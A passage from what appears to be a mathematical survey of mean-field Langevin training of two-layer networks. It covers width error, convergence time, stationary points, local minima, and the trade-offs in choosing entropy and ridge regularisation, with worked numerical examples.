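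J_m(P*) − J(μ̂) ≤ QR²/(2m)

The logistic loss has Q = 1/4, so with R = 1 the bound is 1/(8m), and 125 neurons are enough for an excess of at most 0.001. If the loss were linear in the output, Q would be zero and even a single neuron would have no width error. The proof requires only that the mean square of h under μ̂ is at most R², so h itself can be unbounded. Nitanda's theorem also assumes that the gradient of V_μ is bounded.

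We can check this on the one-number example with λ = 0.1, where P* is a Gaussian. The bound on the excess is 1/m if we use the variance of h instead of its mean square, while the exact excess is 0.15/m. The network's output has variance 0.048/m, compared with 1/m for independent draws. When some neurons push the output too high, the loss pushes the others down, so trained neurons approximate μ̂ better than independent ones would.

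### Reaching the stationary distribution

Nitanda's bound applies at the end of training. The time needed to get there depends on the log-Sobolev constant ᾱ of P*, a joint distribution over all m neurons. The Holley–Stroock lemma gives an estimate of ᾱ that is too small to be useful. The exponent in P* contains the training loss multiplied by m/λ, and the logistic loss can vary by 1 when outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the estimate includes a factor of exp(−m/λ). For 1,000 neurons and λ = 0.1, that factor is exp(−10,000).

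Chewi and colleagues proved a lower bound on ᾱ that does not depend on m. They construct a map that turns a standard Gaussian into P* without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor, so the Gaussian's log-Sobolev inequality carries over to P*, with a constant that depends on that factor. The proof requires the neuron to be Lipschitz in its weights (its output changes at a limited rate as they change), but not smooth or bounded. It therefore covers max(0, w·x) with a fixed output weight, which most of the other theorems exclude.

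The constant in the bound by Chewi and colleagues is very small. In the notation used here, the exponent is of order 1/r + 1/(rλ) + 1/(r³λ²), which grows like 1/λ⁵ if the prior is fixed and is of order 100,000 at λ = 0.1. An earlier bound by Kook and co-authors was worse, with an exponential inside the exponential. Chewi and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent proof by Wang, which covers more general objectives and loses only a polynomial factor in 1/α relative to the constant for one neuron, but includes a factor of the number of weights per neuron.

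Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, avoid ᾱ altogether. They hold all neurons but one fixed and use the log-Sobolev constant α of the remaining neuron's distribution. Their central inequality is

J_m(P) − J(μ̂) ≤ C/m + (λ/(2αm)) ∫ |∇log(P/P*)|² dP

Under the noisy dynamics, J_m falls at a rate of λ²/m times the same integral. So the part of the excess above C/m shrinks at the rate 2αλ, as in an infinitely wide network:

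J_m(P_t) − J(μ̂) ≤ C/m + exp(−2αλt) · (initial excess)

With k steps of size η, the exponent is αληk and the bound gains a term of order η/(αλ). Each neuron's output has to be bounded, here by R. Replacing one neuron then changes the network's output by at most 2R/m, which allows C = 2QR². The same replacement changes m times the logistic loss by at most 2R, so the Holley–Stroock lemma gives α ≥ (2r/λ) · exp(−2R/λ), the same as for infinite width. The width error therefore no longer contains an exponential factor, but the training time still does.

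A related question is whether a good convergence rate for the infinitely wide network always implies one for finite networks. *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2026) relates the two rates for a class of mean-field systems. Here, the entropy sandwich and the log-Sobolev inequality together give a Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the excess by the squared slope of the objective.

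### Sharper estimates for a few neurons

The bounds on J_m limit the joint KL divergence of all m neurons from independent draws, so the KL divergence for any k of them is at most of order k/m. *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) improves this to k²/m², the best possible rate in general. With 10,000 neurons, the bound for a single neuron falls from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, up to constant factors.

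The difference matters for test error. The network's average output over many training runs depends only on the distribution of a single neuron. Reducing the KL divergence from order 1/m to order 1/m² reduces the possible gap between that average and its infinite-width value from about 1/√m to about 1/m. Earlier work on weak propagation of chaos also obtained the rate 1/m, by comparing the expected value of a smooth function of the neurons with its infinite-width limit. The test loss is such a function, so its expected value differs from the infinite-width value by about 1/m when the theorem applies.

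Arnese and Lacker's bound requires the drift of the neurons to have six bounded derivatives, and its constant grows exponentially with training time. To get a bound that holds for all times, they need a weak interaction between neurons and displacement monotonicity, meaning that the drift pulls any two groups of neurons together. For a network, this would require a ridge penalty strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the loss, which excludes the regime with many valleys. Some smoothness is necessary, however, as they show by constructing a drift that is only Lipschitz, for which the KL divergence of one particle falls no faster than m^(−2/d) in d dimensions.

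| Work | Width error | What sets the training time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ren and Wang | λ/(αm) in the excess | α, for one neuron | Smooth, bounded gradient of V_μ |
| Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda | λ/(αm) in the excess | α, with finite steps | The same |
| Nitanda | QR²/(2m) in the excess, after long training | ᾱ, for all neurons | The same |
| Chewi and colleagues | Not the subject of the theorem | A bound on ᾱ without m | Lipschitz neurons, including ReLU |
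| Nitanda, Lee and colleagues | C/m in the excess, at all times | α, for one neuron | Bounded, smooth neurons |
| Arnese and Lacker | k²/m² in the KL divergence of k neurons | Not the subject of the theorem | Six derivatives; a strong pull and weak interaction for all times |

### Carrying the bound to the network's test loss

Earlier papers lost some of these gains when they converted the excess into an output error. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda use the Wasserstein distance, which brings back a factor of 1/α but allows unbounded Lipschitz neurons. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error at a single input by a quantity that falls like 1/√m. Their bound on the largest error over all inputs in a cube is of order √(d/(λm)) after long training. For a test loss averaged over new inputs, the Donsker–Varadhan calculation at the start of this section is enough, and it gives a mean squared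 error that falls like 1/m.

Another way to lower the error is to train M networks separately and average them. In Nitanda, Lee and colleagues' bound, the part of the mean squared error due to random variation falls like 1/M, but averaging does not reduce a part of order 1/(λm) that all the networks share. They also trained and averaged several LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen language model, although the theory does not apply to this case. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the averaged adapter had a mean accuracy of 82.7% on eight commonsense tasks, compared with 78.7% for the best single adapter.

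The following table collects the errors for the running example, with the logistic loss, |h| ≤ 1, a standard normal prior and 10,000 examples. The gap is the average bound from the complexity lemma. The width error is for 10,000 neurons with C = 0.5. The last column gives the time after which stopping early adds at most 0.02 to the expected test loss, assuming the neurons start from the prior and take very small steps.

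| λ | Gap of μ̂ | Width error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.046 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

These terms add to the expected training loss of μ̂. A user who measures the finite network's training loss instead has to count the width and stopping errors twice, because the finite network and μ̂ may differ as much in training loss as in test loss.

A network of 10,000 neurons is wide enough at either temperature, and four times as many would halve the width error. No practical increase in computing power would make the training time at the lower temperature feasible. At λ = 1 the training time is short, but the term λKL(μ°‖ν) then equals the full KL divergence, and a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 0.69.

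## What a stationary point guarantees

Training usually stops when the loss curve goes flat. How much that guarantees depends on what has stopped changing, and papers call three different objects "stationary".

| Object | What stays the same | What keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network with noise | The distribution μ of the neurons | The weights of each neuron |
| Network of m neurons with noise | The joint distribution of all m neurons over many training runs | The weights and outputs in any one run |
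| Network of m neurons without noise | The weights | Nothing |

With noise, the gradients do not vanish at the end of training, so the gradient norm is the wrong check for convergence. Without data, for example, the neurons settle into the prior distribution and the gradient at a neuron is 2rθ. Its mean squared length is 2rλD, where D is the number of weights per neuron. With λ = 0.1, r = 0.05 and D = 100, the typical length is 1.

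### With entropy, only the minimiser is stationary

In the Fokker–Planck equation, neurons at θ move with the velocity

−∇(V_μ(θ) + r|θ|² + λ log μ(θ))

where the last term stands for the noise. The regularised objective J falls at a rate equal to the mean squared velocity. That rate is zero only where the Gibbs condition holds, which is at the minimiser μ̂, so an infinitely wide noisy network has no bad stationary distributions.

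In practice training stops when μ is only nearly stationary. Let ε² be the mean squared velocity and π the Gibbs distribution of μ. The velocity equals −λ∇log(μ/π), so ε² is λ² times the relative Fisher information. The log-Sobolev inequality then gives KL(μ‖π) ≤ ε²/(2αλ²). The excess objective is at most λKL(μ‖π), by the entropy sandwich, and so

J(μ) − J(μ̂) ≤ ε²/(2αλ)

Chizat uses the same two steps to prove that training converges. Since ε² is also the rate at which the objective falls during training, the bound means that when the objective is falling slowly, it is close to its minimum.

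The bound on the excess also limits the KL divergence from the prior. Since J(μ̂) is at most L(ν), the distribution μ satisfies KL(μ‖ν) ≤ M with

M = [L(ν) + ε²/(2αλ)]/λ

The complexity lemma turns M into a bound on the gap, and for the logistic loss with |h| ≤ 1 the expected test loss is at most

L(μ°) + λKL(μ°‖ν) + ε²/(2αλ) + 2√(2M/n)

for any comparison distribution μ°. The table evaluates these terms for n = 10,000, a standard normal prior and the lower bound α ≥ exp(−2/λ).

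| λ | Bound on α | Excess when ε = 0.05 | M | Gap | ε needed for an excess of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 1.66 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10⁷ | 220 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

At λ = 0.1 the bound is useless, because a network that always outputs zero already has an objective of 0.69.

When α is small, training can almost stop before the objective reaches its minimum. Suppose the Gibbs distribution has two equal peaks, at −5 and 5, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. If 90% of the neurons are in the left peak and 10% in the right, with the correct shape within each, then KL(μ‖π) is 0.37. At λ = 0.1 the root-mean-square velocity is only 0.0003. If the loss is linear in the output, the objective exceeds its minimum by exactly λKL(μ‖π), or 0.037, but falls by only about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per unit of time. Removing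 the excess at that rate would take about 400,000 units of time, and the loss curve would look as though training had finished.

The duality gap λKL(μ‖π) detects this failure because it bounds the excess without using α. Nitanda and colleagues compare KL(μ‖π) to the squared length of the gradient in ordinary optimisation.

### What stationarity adds to the bound on the gap

If the neurons start from the prior and the steps are very small, the gap bound does not need stationarity. The objective starts at L(ν) and never rises, so KL(μ‖ν) is at most L(ν)/λ throughout training. At λ = 0.1 the expected gap is therefore at most 0.075, instead of the 220 in the table. Adding 0.075 to the measured training loss gives a bound on the expected test loss, however far the network is from μ̂.

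Stationarity gives a reason to expect a low training loss. Without it, nothing connects the trained network to the comparison distribution μ°.

Training reaches a small velocity quickly at any temperature. The objective can fall by at most 0.693 in total, so ε² must be 0.0007 or less at some moment in the first 1,000 units of time. The exponentially long training times in the convergence theorems come entirely from the factor 1/α that converts a small velocity into a small excess.

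### The long-run distribution of a finite noisy network

A network of m neurons settles at a joint distribution P*, apart from a shift due to the finite step size. By Nitanda's bound, its objective J_m is at most 1/(8m) above J(μ̂) for the logistic loss with |h| ≤ 1. With 10,000 neurons and λ = 0.1, the conversion from objective to output error then puts its expected test loss at most 0.025 above that of μ̂. With 10,000 examples the whole guarantee is

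expected test loss ≤ L(μ°) + λKL(μ°‖ν) + 0.075 + 0.025

This applies to the average over many runs. A single run can do worse.

There is also an approximate version. Let ε² now be the mean squared velocity per neuron under the joint distribution P, which is λ²/m times the Fisher information of P relative to P*. Substituting this into the central inequality of Nitanda, Lee and colleagues gives

J_m(P) − J(μ̂) ≤ C/m + ε²/(2αλ)

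The last term is the same as at infinite width and uses the log-Sobolev constant of a single neuron. So a finite width adds little, but the weakness at small α remains.

### A zero gradient without noise

With the ridge penalty but no noise, there are stationary points that fit the data badly. One example is a network of neurons a·tanh(w·x) with every weight equal to zero. The derivative of a neuron's output with respect to a is tanh(w·x), which is zero because w = 0. The derivative with respect to w is proportional to a, so it is also zero, as is the gradient of the ridge penalty. The network therefore has zero gradient on any data. If every label is 1,000, gradient descent started at this network stays there, with a squared loss of a million.

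The zero network does not depend on the training data, so its expected generalisation gap is exactly zero. A bound on the gap therefore cannot rule out a network that has learned nothing from that data.

One might hope that a slight disturbance would always free the network, but sometimes it does not. Take two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = −1, and let r = 0.01. At the zero network the first variation of the loss is

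V(a, w) = −2a·t³/(1 + t²), where t = tanh(w)

For small weights this is at least −2|a||w|³, while the ridge penalty adds at least 2r|a||w|. By convexity, any network whose hidden weights are all at most √r = 0.1 in size has an objective at least as high as the zero network's, whatever its width or output weights. The zero network is therefore a local minimum, with an objective of 2.5. A network with half its neurons at w = 0.5 and half at w = 3 does much better, reaching 1.35 when the output weights are solved for exactly.

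Neurons drawn from a Gaussian prior also output zero for every input, so the prior takes the place of the zero network in the noisy problem. But the prior is stationary only if V_ν is constant, which would mean that no single neuron could reduce the loss.

### A test that separates good points from bad

The first variation of the loss plus the ridge penalty is U(θ) = V_μ(θ) + r|θ|². Without noise, a network is stationary when U has zero gradient at each of its neurons. At a global minimum, every neuron must also be where U is lowest. Chizat and Bach prove the corresponding condition for a more general problem in which the total mass of the neurons can vary.

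Convexity turns this difference into a number. For any other distribution μ′, the loss lies above its tangent at μ, so

[objective of μ] − [objective of μ′] ≤ ∫U dμ − ∫U dμ′

The last integral is at least the minimum of U. Therefore

excess objective ≤ (average of U over the neurons) − (minimum of U over all θ)

The bound holds for any network, stationary or not. If the right side is zero, the network is a global minimum. If the right side is positive at a stationary point, adding neurons at the minimum of U would reduce the objective.

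For the two-example problem, U averages zero over the neurons of the zero network, and its minimum is −24.8, at a = 50 and w = 4.23. So the excess is at most 24.8, although the whole objective is only 2.5. The bound is this loose because a tangent ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters when one neuron can have an output weight of 50. For the squared loss we can include the curvature exactly. The best fraction of neurons to move to that minimum is then 0.5% (five in a network of 1,000), which lowers the objective by about 0.06.

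The test uses the slope of the loss on each training example, which is 2(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) for the squared loss. It is a search for the single neuron a·g(w, x) that minimises the average of slope times output plus the ridge penalty r(a² + |w|²). If G(w) is the average of g(w, xᵢ) times the slope, the best a for a given w is −G(w)/(2r). This leaves only r|w|² − G(w)²/(4r) to minimise over w.

How hard the search is depends on the type of neuron. With d inputs and the ridge penalty, the condition for a stationary point to be a global minimum is:

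| Neuron | Condition | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| a·(w·x) | The average of slope times xᵢ has length at most 2r | One vector |
| (w·x)² | The average of slope times xᵢxᵢᵀ, plus r times the identity, has no negative eigenvalue | One eigenvalue of a d × d matrix |
| a·max(0, w·x) | \|G(w)\| ≤ 2r for every w of length 1 | Search over regions, up to about nᵈ of them |
| a·tanh(w·x) | No θ has a lower U than the neurons do | Non-convex search in d dimensions |

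The earlier ReLU problem, with y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 2 at x = 2, illustrates the third condition. A network with slope b on positive inputs has |G(1)| = 5(1 − b). At the zero network this is 5, far above the threshold of 0.02 for r = 0.01. At the minimiser, b = 1 − 0.4r and |G(1)| equals the threshold.

For ReLU neurons, G is linear within any region where w activates the same training examples. With two inputs, 10,000 examples divide the plane of hidden weights into at most 20,000 sectors, and a computer can check them all, but this is not feasible with 100 inputs. Chizat and Bach note that for homogeneous activations such as ReLU, finding the best neuron is NP-hard. A user can instead run gradient descent on U from many random starting points. If this finds a better neuron, the network is not optimal, but a failed search does not prove that the network is optimal.

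With entropy, the same tangent argument gives the bound λKL(μ‖π). A soft minimum, −λ log ∫exp(−U(θ)/λ) dθ, replaces the minimum of U and approaches it as λ falls. Random sampling estimates this integral well when λ is large, but when λ is small, a small region of θ dominates the integral, and finding that region is as hard as finding the minimum itself.

### When gradient descent avoids the bad points

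Chizat and Bach note that their objective has many local minima. They prove that training avoids these from suitable starting points, but not that every stationary distribution is good. Their theorem requires the neuron's output and the penalty to scale together. Either both grow with the square of θ, as for a·max(0, w·x) with a ridge penalty, or both grow in proportion to the output weight. A neuron a·tanh(w·x) with a ridge penalty fits neither case, because doubling a doubles the output but quadruples the penalty on a.

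ReLU gives the simplest example of why scaling helps. Multiplying θ by c multiplies U by c², so if U is negative at some θ, it becomes more negative as the neuron grows. Gradient descent therefore lengthens any neuron pointing in that direction, at an exponential rate near the stationary point, so even a tiny share of such neurons is enough to escape it. Chizat and Bach's separation condition on the starting point ensures that some neurons always point in such a direction, and they show that training preserves this condition. The theorem assumes that training converges and gives no minimum width.

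According to *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization* (2025), *early alignment* results by Boursier and Flammarion show that even infinitely wide ReLU networks can converge to bad local minima of the unpenalised loss if the weights start small enough. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* found in experiments on narrow networks that standard gradient descent easily gets stuck in such minima, with a probability that seemed to approach 1 as the networks grew.

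Without any penalty, a stationary distribution is a global minimum if its neurons fill the whole weight space, because V_μ is then constant everywhere and no neuron can reduce the errors. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a result of this kind, with zero loss at the limit, but it assumes that training converges. It describes that assumption as unproven even for networks with one hidden layer, unless one adds noise or a suitable penalty. With a ridge penalty, this argument fails for the usual neurons. If they filled the whole space, V_μ would have to equal −r|θ|² plus a constant, and the average of tanh or ReLU neurons over the data does not have that form.

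### Quadratic and linear neurons

For quadratic neurons h = (w·x)², a zero gradient can guarantee a small test error. The network's output is xᵀSx, where S is the average of wwᵀ over the neurons, so the loss is convex in S. The gradient of the loss with respect to S is a matrix R, the average over examples of xᵢxᵢᵀ times the slope of the loss in the network's output. The gradient at neuron w is 2Rw. If this is zero for every neuron and the neurons span the input space, then R is zero and the network is at a global minimum of the loss. The zero network is also stationary, but its neurons don't span the input space.

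*Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) studies this case when the labels come from another quadratic network whose weight matrix has full rank. If the trained network's weight vectors do not span the input space, its loss exceeds a fixed positive level, called the energy barrier. Gradient descent with small steps that starts below this barrier can therefore stop only at a global minimum.

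With enough examples, fitting the training data then determines the test error. The paper shows that the number needed is d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries in the matrix S, which is 5,050 for d = 100. The peer-reviewed version, *Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations*, extends the guarantee to approximately stationary points of full rank, which are approximate global minima of both the training and the test loss.

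For linear neurons a·(w·x) with a ridge penalty, the zero network is the only stationary point that can fail to be a global minimum. Let u be the average of slope times xᵢ. A zero gradient requires au = −2rw and w·u = −2ra at every neuron. Substituting one equation into the other gives either a = 0 and w = 0, or |u| = 2r. If |u| = 2r, the network passes the first-variation test and is therefore a global minimum. Otherwise every neuron is zero.

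Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Approximate Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks*, prove test-error bounds for linear two-layer networks at and near stationary points. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds match those for global minima. Because the zero network is also stationary for linear neurons, such a theorem has to exclude it. The earlier version, *Statistical Guarantees for Approximate Stationary Points of Simple Neural Networks* (2022), uses a definition of stationary points that includes the zero network, so its first theorem needs an additional condition.

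Taheri and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks if the hidden weights at the stationary point are nearly identical to those of the target network. This assumes away the hard part of training, which is finding the hidden weights. With those weights fixed, the loss is convex in the output weights, so a zero gradient guarantees that the output weights minimise it.

Results for more general networks depend on the path of training. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study a broad family of deep networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and no noise. They assume that the zero network is a stationary point of the training loss, as it is for tanh networks. Their first theorem guarantees that the regularised objective falls while the norm of the weight vector exceeds a threshold,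 so it does not rule out training ending near the zero network.

Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which training comes close to a global minimum of the training loss. They then split the test error into three parts. The first depends on label noise and on how well the training inputs cover the input space, the second on the remaining training error, and the third on how much the learned function varies between training inputs.

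### Stable minima of ReLU networks

Another approach considers only the stationary points where gradient descent can settle. Near a minimum, a step of size η multiplies the displacement in a direction of curvature κ by 1 − ηκ, so the displacement does not grow if κ is at most 2/η. A minimum is stable if its largest curvature meets this bound, so gradient descent with larger steps can settle only at flatter minima.

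Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, bound the generalisation gap of stable minima in two-layer ReLU networks by n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithms and constants. With d = 10 inputs and n = 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.66, and halving it would take about four million times as many examples.

Part of this is unavoidable, because they also prove a lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) on both the gap and the worst-case squared error. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.19 for d = 10 and 0.83 for d = 100. The corresponding factor for Wang and Lin's wide networks with a ridge penalty, √(d log n / n), is 0.10 for d = 10 and 0.30 for d = 100.

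Stability also doesn't guarantee a low training loss. Suppose no neuron is active on any training example and the network's output bias equals the average label. If the loss is half the mean squared error, every gradient is zero and the only curvature is 1, from the bias. The network is therefore stable for any step size up to 2, although it predicts the same value for every training example.

The poor rates in high dimensions come from neurons that are active on very few examples. A neuron that is active on one example in 10,000 contributes to the curvature only through that example, so its weights can be very large without making the minimum sharp. In high dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any single point from the others, so a network can have many such neurons. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. The ridge penalty prevents it by penalising large weights directly.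 In one of their simulations, gradient descent with a large step size and no penalty reached a mean squared error of 1.105, and adding a ridge penalty reduced it to 0.055.

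## Choosing the regularisation strength

In that simulation a ridge penalty cut the error twentyfold, but too strong a penalty or too much entropy regularisation keeps the network's output near zero. The guarantees so far take λ and r as given. A user has to choose both, and the bounds on bias, generalisation gap and training time favour different values.

### Converting the symbols

Papers that recommend a value for λ rarely use that symbol, so the table converts the notation of the works relevant to the choice. Two of these works are cited here for the first time. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, write the objective as Mei and colleagues do, and *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses an inverse temperature β̄.

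| Work | λ | r | Variance of the prior, λ/2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Particle Dual Averaging* | λ₂ | λ₁ | λ₂/2λ₁ |
| Aminian and colleagues, with the ridge penalty | σ²/2β² | 1/2β² | σ²/2 |
| Tzen and Raginsky | τ/β | 1/2β | τ |
| Mei and colleagues; Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar | 1/β | λ/2 | 1/(βλ) |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | 1/β | Proportional to λ | Proportional to 1/(βλ) |
| *Width-Robust Learnability* | 1/β̄ | Set through the prior | Set through the prior |

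The Aminian row only converts notation. Their theorem for networks does not cover the ridge penalty, because it needs a penalty that grows much faster. Where a paper uses half the squared error, converting to the full squared error doubles both penalty coefficients but leaves the prior unchanged.

Other papers define a temperature T for the whole network, with the probability density of the weights proportional to exp(−loss/T). For m neurons, T = λ/m. The factor 1/m also appears in ordinary training code, where the learning rate multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. There, the weight-decay coefficient is 2r/m, and the noise added to each weight has variance 2λ/m times the learning rate. With m = 1,000, λ = 0.02 and r = 0.01, both T and the weight-decay coefficient are 0.00002. Doubling the width without changing these settings doubles both λ and r.

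### The width of the prior

The ratio λ/r fixes the prior, so lowering λ alone changes both the prior and the strength of the penalty for departing from it. With r = 0.05, cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.001 shrinks the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. Changing λ and r in proportion changes only the strength of the penalty.

There is a simple rule for the best width. Let s² be the prior's variance and D the number of weights per neuron. For a comparison distribution μ° that fits the data, the part of KL(μ°‖ν) that depends on s is

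D·log s + (average of |θ|² under μ°)/(2s²)

The KL divergence of μ° from a Gaussian prior centred at the origin with standard deviation s is smallest when s² equals the average squared weight under μ°. Suppose each neuron has 100 weights, and μ° is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, centred at distance 5 from the origin. The best s is then 1.12, which gives a divergence of 11.2. The divergence is 12.5 for s = 1, 35 for s = 2 and 131 for s = 0.5. A prior that is too narrow therefore gives a larger divergence than one that is too wide by the same factor.

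The width affects training speed much less than λ does. For bounded neurons, the guaranteed rate is 4r·exp(−2B/λ), where B is the largest possible size of the first variation of the loss. At a fixed λ, halving s² doubles r and so doubles the rate, whereas λ appears in the exponent.

### Balancing the bias against the gap

Let K be the KL divergence from the prior of a distribution that fits the training data perfectly. The minimiser's training loss is then at most λK. If the gap is at most c/(λn), as the stability argument gives on average, then

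expected test loss ≤ λK + c/(λn)

The bound is smallest when its two terms are equal. This happens at λ = √(c/(Kn)), where the bound is 2√(cK/n). With c = 1, K = 10 and n = 10,000, the best λ is about 0.003 and the bound is about 0.063. Four times as many examples would halve both. The last column of the table shows how long training takes to cut the excess objective 100-fold under the log-Sobolev guarantee, with B = 1 and s = 1.

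| λ | Bias, λK | Gap, 1/(λn) | Bound on test loss | Guaranteed training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10⁸⁹ |
| 0.0032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 10²⁷⁸ |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10⁸⁷² |

The value c = 1 is only illustrative. For a loss with slope at most 1 and |h| ≤ 1, the stability argument gives c = 2, which raises the bound to 2√(2K/n) = 0.089. The complexity lemma bounds the gap by the same number at every λ. So when some μ° fits perfectly, the complexity bound keeps improving as λ falls towards zero, and the balanced choice of λ gives no better bound than that limit.

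Labels are usually noisy, however, and then no μ° with a moderate K fits them. *Width-Robust Learnability* covers this case for infinitely wide networks. If some distribution has loss ε₀ and KL divergence K, the training loss is at most ε₀ + λK and the KL divergence of the trained network is at most K + ε₀/λ. To reach a target loss ε, the paper sets λ = (ε − ε₀)/(2K). With ε₀ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and K = 10, λ is 0.0025. The training loss is then at most 0.075, but the KL divergence can be as high as 30, three times that of the comparison distribution. With noisy labels, lowering λ therefore loosens the bound on the KL divergence, since ε₀/λ grows without limit as λ falls.

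The best λ also depends on the kind of guarantee. For the expected test loss, Aminian and colleagues choose λ of order n^(−1/2). For the mean square of the test loss, which also reflects unlucky training sets, they choose λ of order n^(−1/3) and get a bound of order n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, these values are 0.01 and 0.046 for 10,000 examples.

*Particle Dual Averaging* sets λ = 1/√n and scales r in proportion to λ, which keeps the prior fixed. Its classification theorem requires K ≤ 1/2. With K = 1/2, n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the bias is 0.005, the complexity term 0.113 and the confidence term 0.244, so the bound on the misclassification rate is 0.36. Doubling or halving λ would hardly change this bound.

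For a linear model, the balance gives a range instead of a single value. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) finds that an inverse temperature β well above the number of weights and well below n keeps the gap small without much harm to the fit. With 100 weights, 10,000 examples and β = 1,000, the noise adds at most 100/(2β) = 0.05 to the training loss. This β applies to the whole model, so it equals m/λ for a mean-field network with m neurons. With 10,000 neurons and λ = 0.1, β is 100,000, which is ten times n, so the condition fails. The complexity lemma still bounds the gap by 0.075 because it uses the KL divergence per neuron.

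### Why provable speed needs a larger λ

At the balanced λ, Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda's form of the log-Sobolev bound contains the factor exp(−4B/λ) = exp(−1265) for B = 1. The sharper form has exp(−632), which is no more useful. If we allow a training time of a million, the sharper form requires λ ≥ 0.18. The bias bound at K = 10 is then 1.8, which is larger than the squared loss of 1 that a network gets by always outputting zero on labels of ±1. The statistical formula gives λ = 0.18 for a training set of three examples.

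The conflict disappears if we multiply the network's output by a large factor A, as Chen and colleagues did. Suppose a distribution fits the data without this factor, and let X be its χ² divergence from the prior. If the prior's output is zero, some distribution fits the data with the factor and has K at most X/A². For a loss with slope at most 1, c becomes 2A² and B becomes A. The balanced bound is 2√(2X/n) for every A, but the exponent in the log-Sobolev bound becomes −√(2Xn)/A, which approaches zero as A grows. With X = 10 and n = 10,000, setting A = 447 makes the exponent about −1, while the bound on the test loss stays at 0.089.

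But K is then only 0.00005, so the neurons have hardly moved and the network is a kernel method. For targets that a kernel method learns badly, X is very large and the bound is useless. The trade-off between statistics and speed is therefore a problem for networks that learn features.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a convergence rate for deep networks that does not depend on the noise, but the required width grows like n times the inverse temperature, divided by a constant that measures how well separated the inputs are. At λ = 0.003 and n = 10,000, this is about three million neurons before dividing by the constant. In the mean-field bounds, lower noise instead increases the training time but not the required width.

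### Strong entropy keeps the neurons near the prior

When λ is large enough, the minimiser barely differs from the prior. Tzen and Raginsky prove that its KL divergence from the prior is then at most κs²/λ², and its squared Wasserstein distance at most κs⁴/λ², where κ depends on the bounds on the target, the neurons and their gradients.

A short argument gives explicit constants. By the Gibbs condition, the gradient of log(μ̂/ν) is −∇V/λ, where V is the first variation of the loss at μ̂. If ∇V is never longer than G, the log-Sobolev inequality for the prior gives

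KL(μ̂‖ν) ≤ s²G²/(2λ²)

Talagrand's inequality for Gaussians bounds the squared Wasserstein distance by 2s² times the KL divergence, so the distance is at most s²G/λ.

With s = G = 1, the KL divergence is at most 0.005 at λ = 10 and 0.5 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 this bound rises to 50, and the simpler bound L(ν)/λ, which is 6.9 for the logistic loss, is tighter. The two bounds are equal at λ = 0.72.

Tzen and Raginsky also bound the risk, which is the squared error over the input distribution. If some μ° reproduces the target exactly, the risk is at most 2λKL(μ°‖ν), where the 2 comes from halving the squared error in their objective. Their general bound also allows comparison distributions that bunch all the neurons at a few points and so have infinite KL divergence:

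risk of μ̂ ≤ min over μ of [risk of μ + 2r·(average of |θ|²)] + λD·log(1 + 2κs²/λ)

The last term comes from spreading out a bunched solution, and it grows with the number of weights per neuron. With D = 100 and κ = s = 1, it is 1.95 at λ = 0.003 and 0.10 at λ = 0.0001. A target whose best neurons are tightly bunched therefore needs λ well below 1/D.

The value of λ alone does not show whether a network is in the lazy regime, because neurons can also stay near the prior when λ is small and the prior is narrow. In Tzen and Raginsky's example of lazy training, λ = ε/D and s² = ε²/D for a small ε. With ε = 0.1 and D = 100, λ is 0.001 and s is 0.01. A typical neuron starts at distance 0.1 from the origin and moves a distance of order 0.1, although the KL divergence can be of order 100. If the target has a distribution μ° with KL divergence of order D, the risk is still of order ε.

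### Low temperature with weight decay

When λ goes to zero with r fixed, K grows like 1/λ, and the bias λK tends to r times the average squared length of the neurons in μ° instead of to zero. The formula √(c/(Kn)) does not apply in this limit because it assumes a fixed prior.

In the earlier problem with two training points, the neurons gathered around a single half-line as λ fell. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar prove a general version for ReLU neurons a·max(0, w·x + b) and the squared loss. Let P be the number of ways in which a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups, counting the split that leaves one group empty. In the limit:

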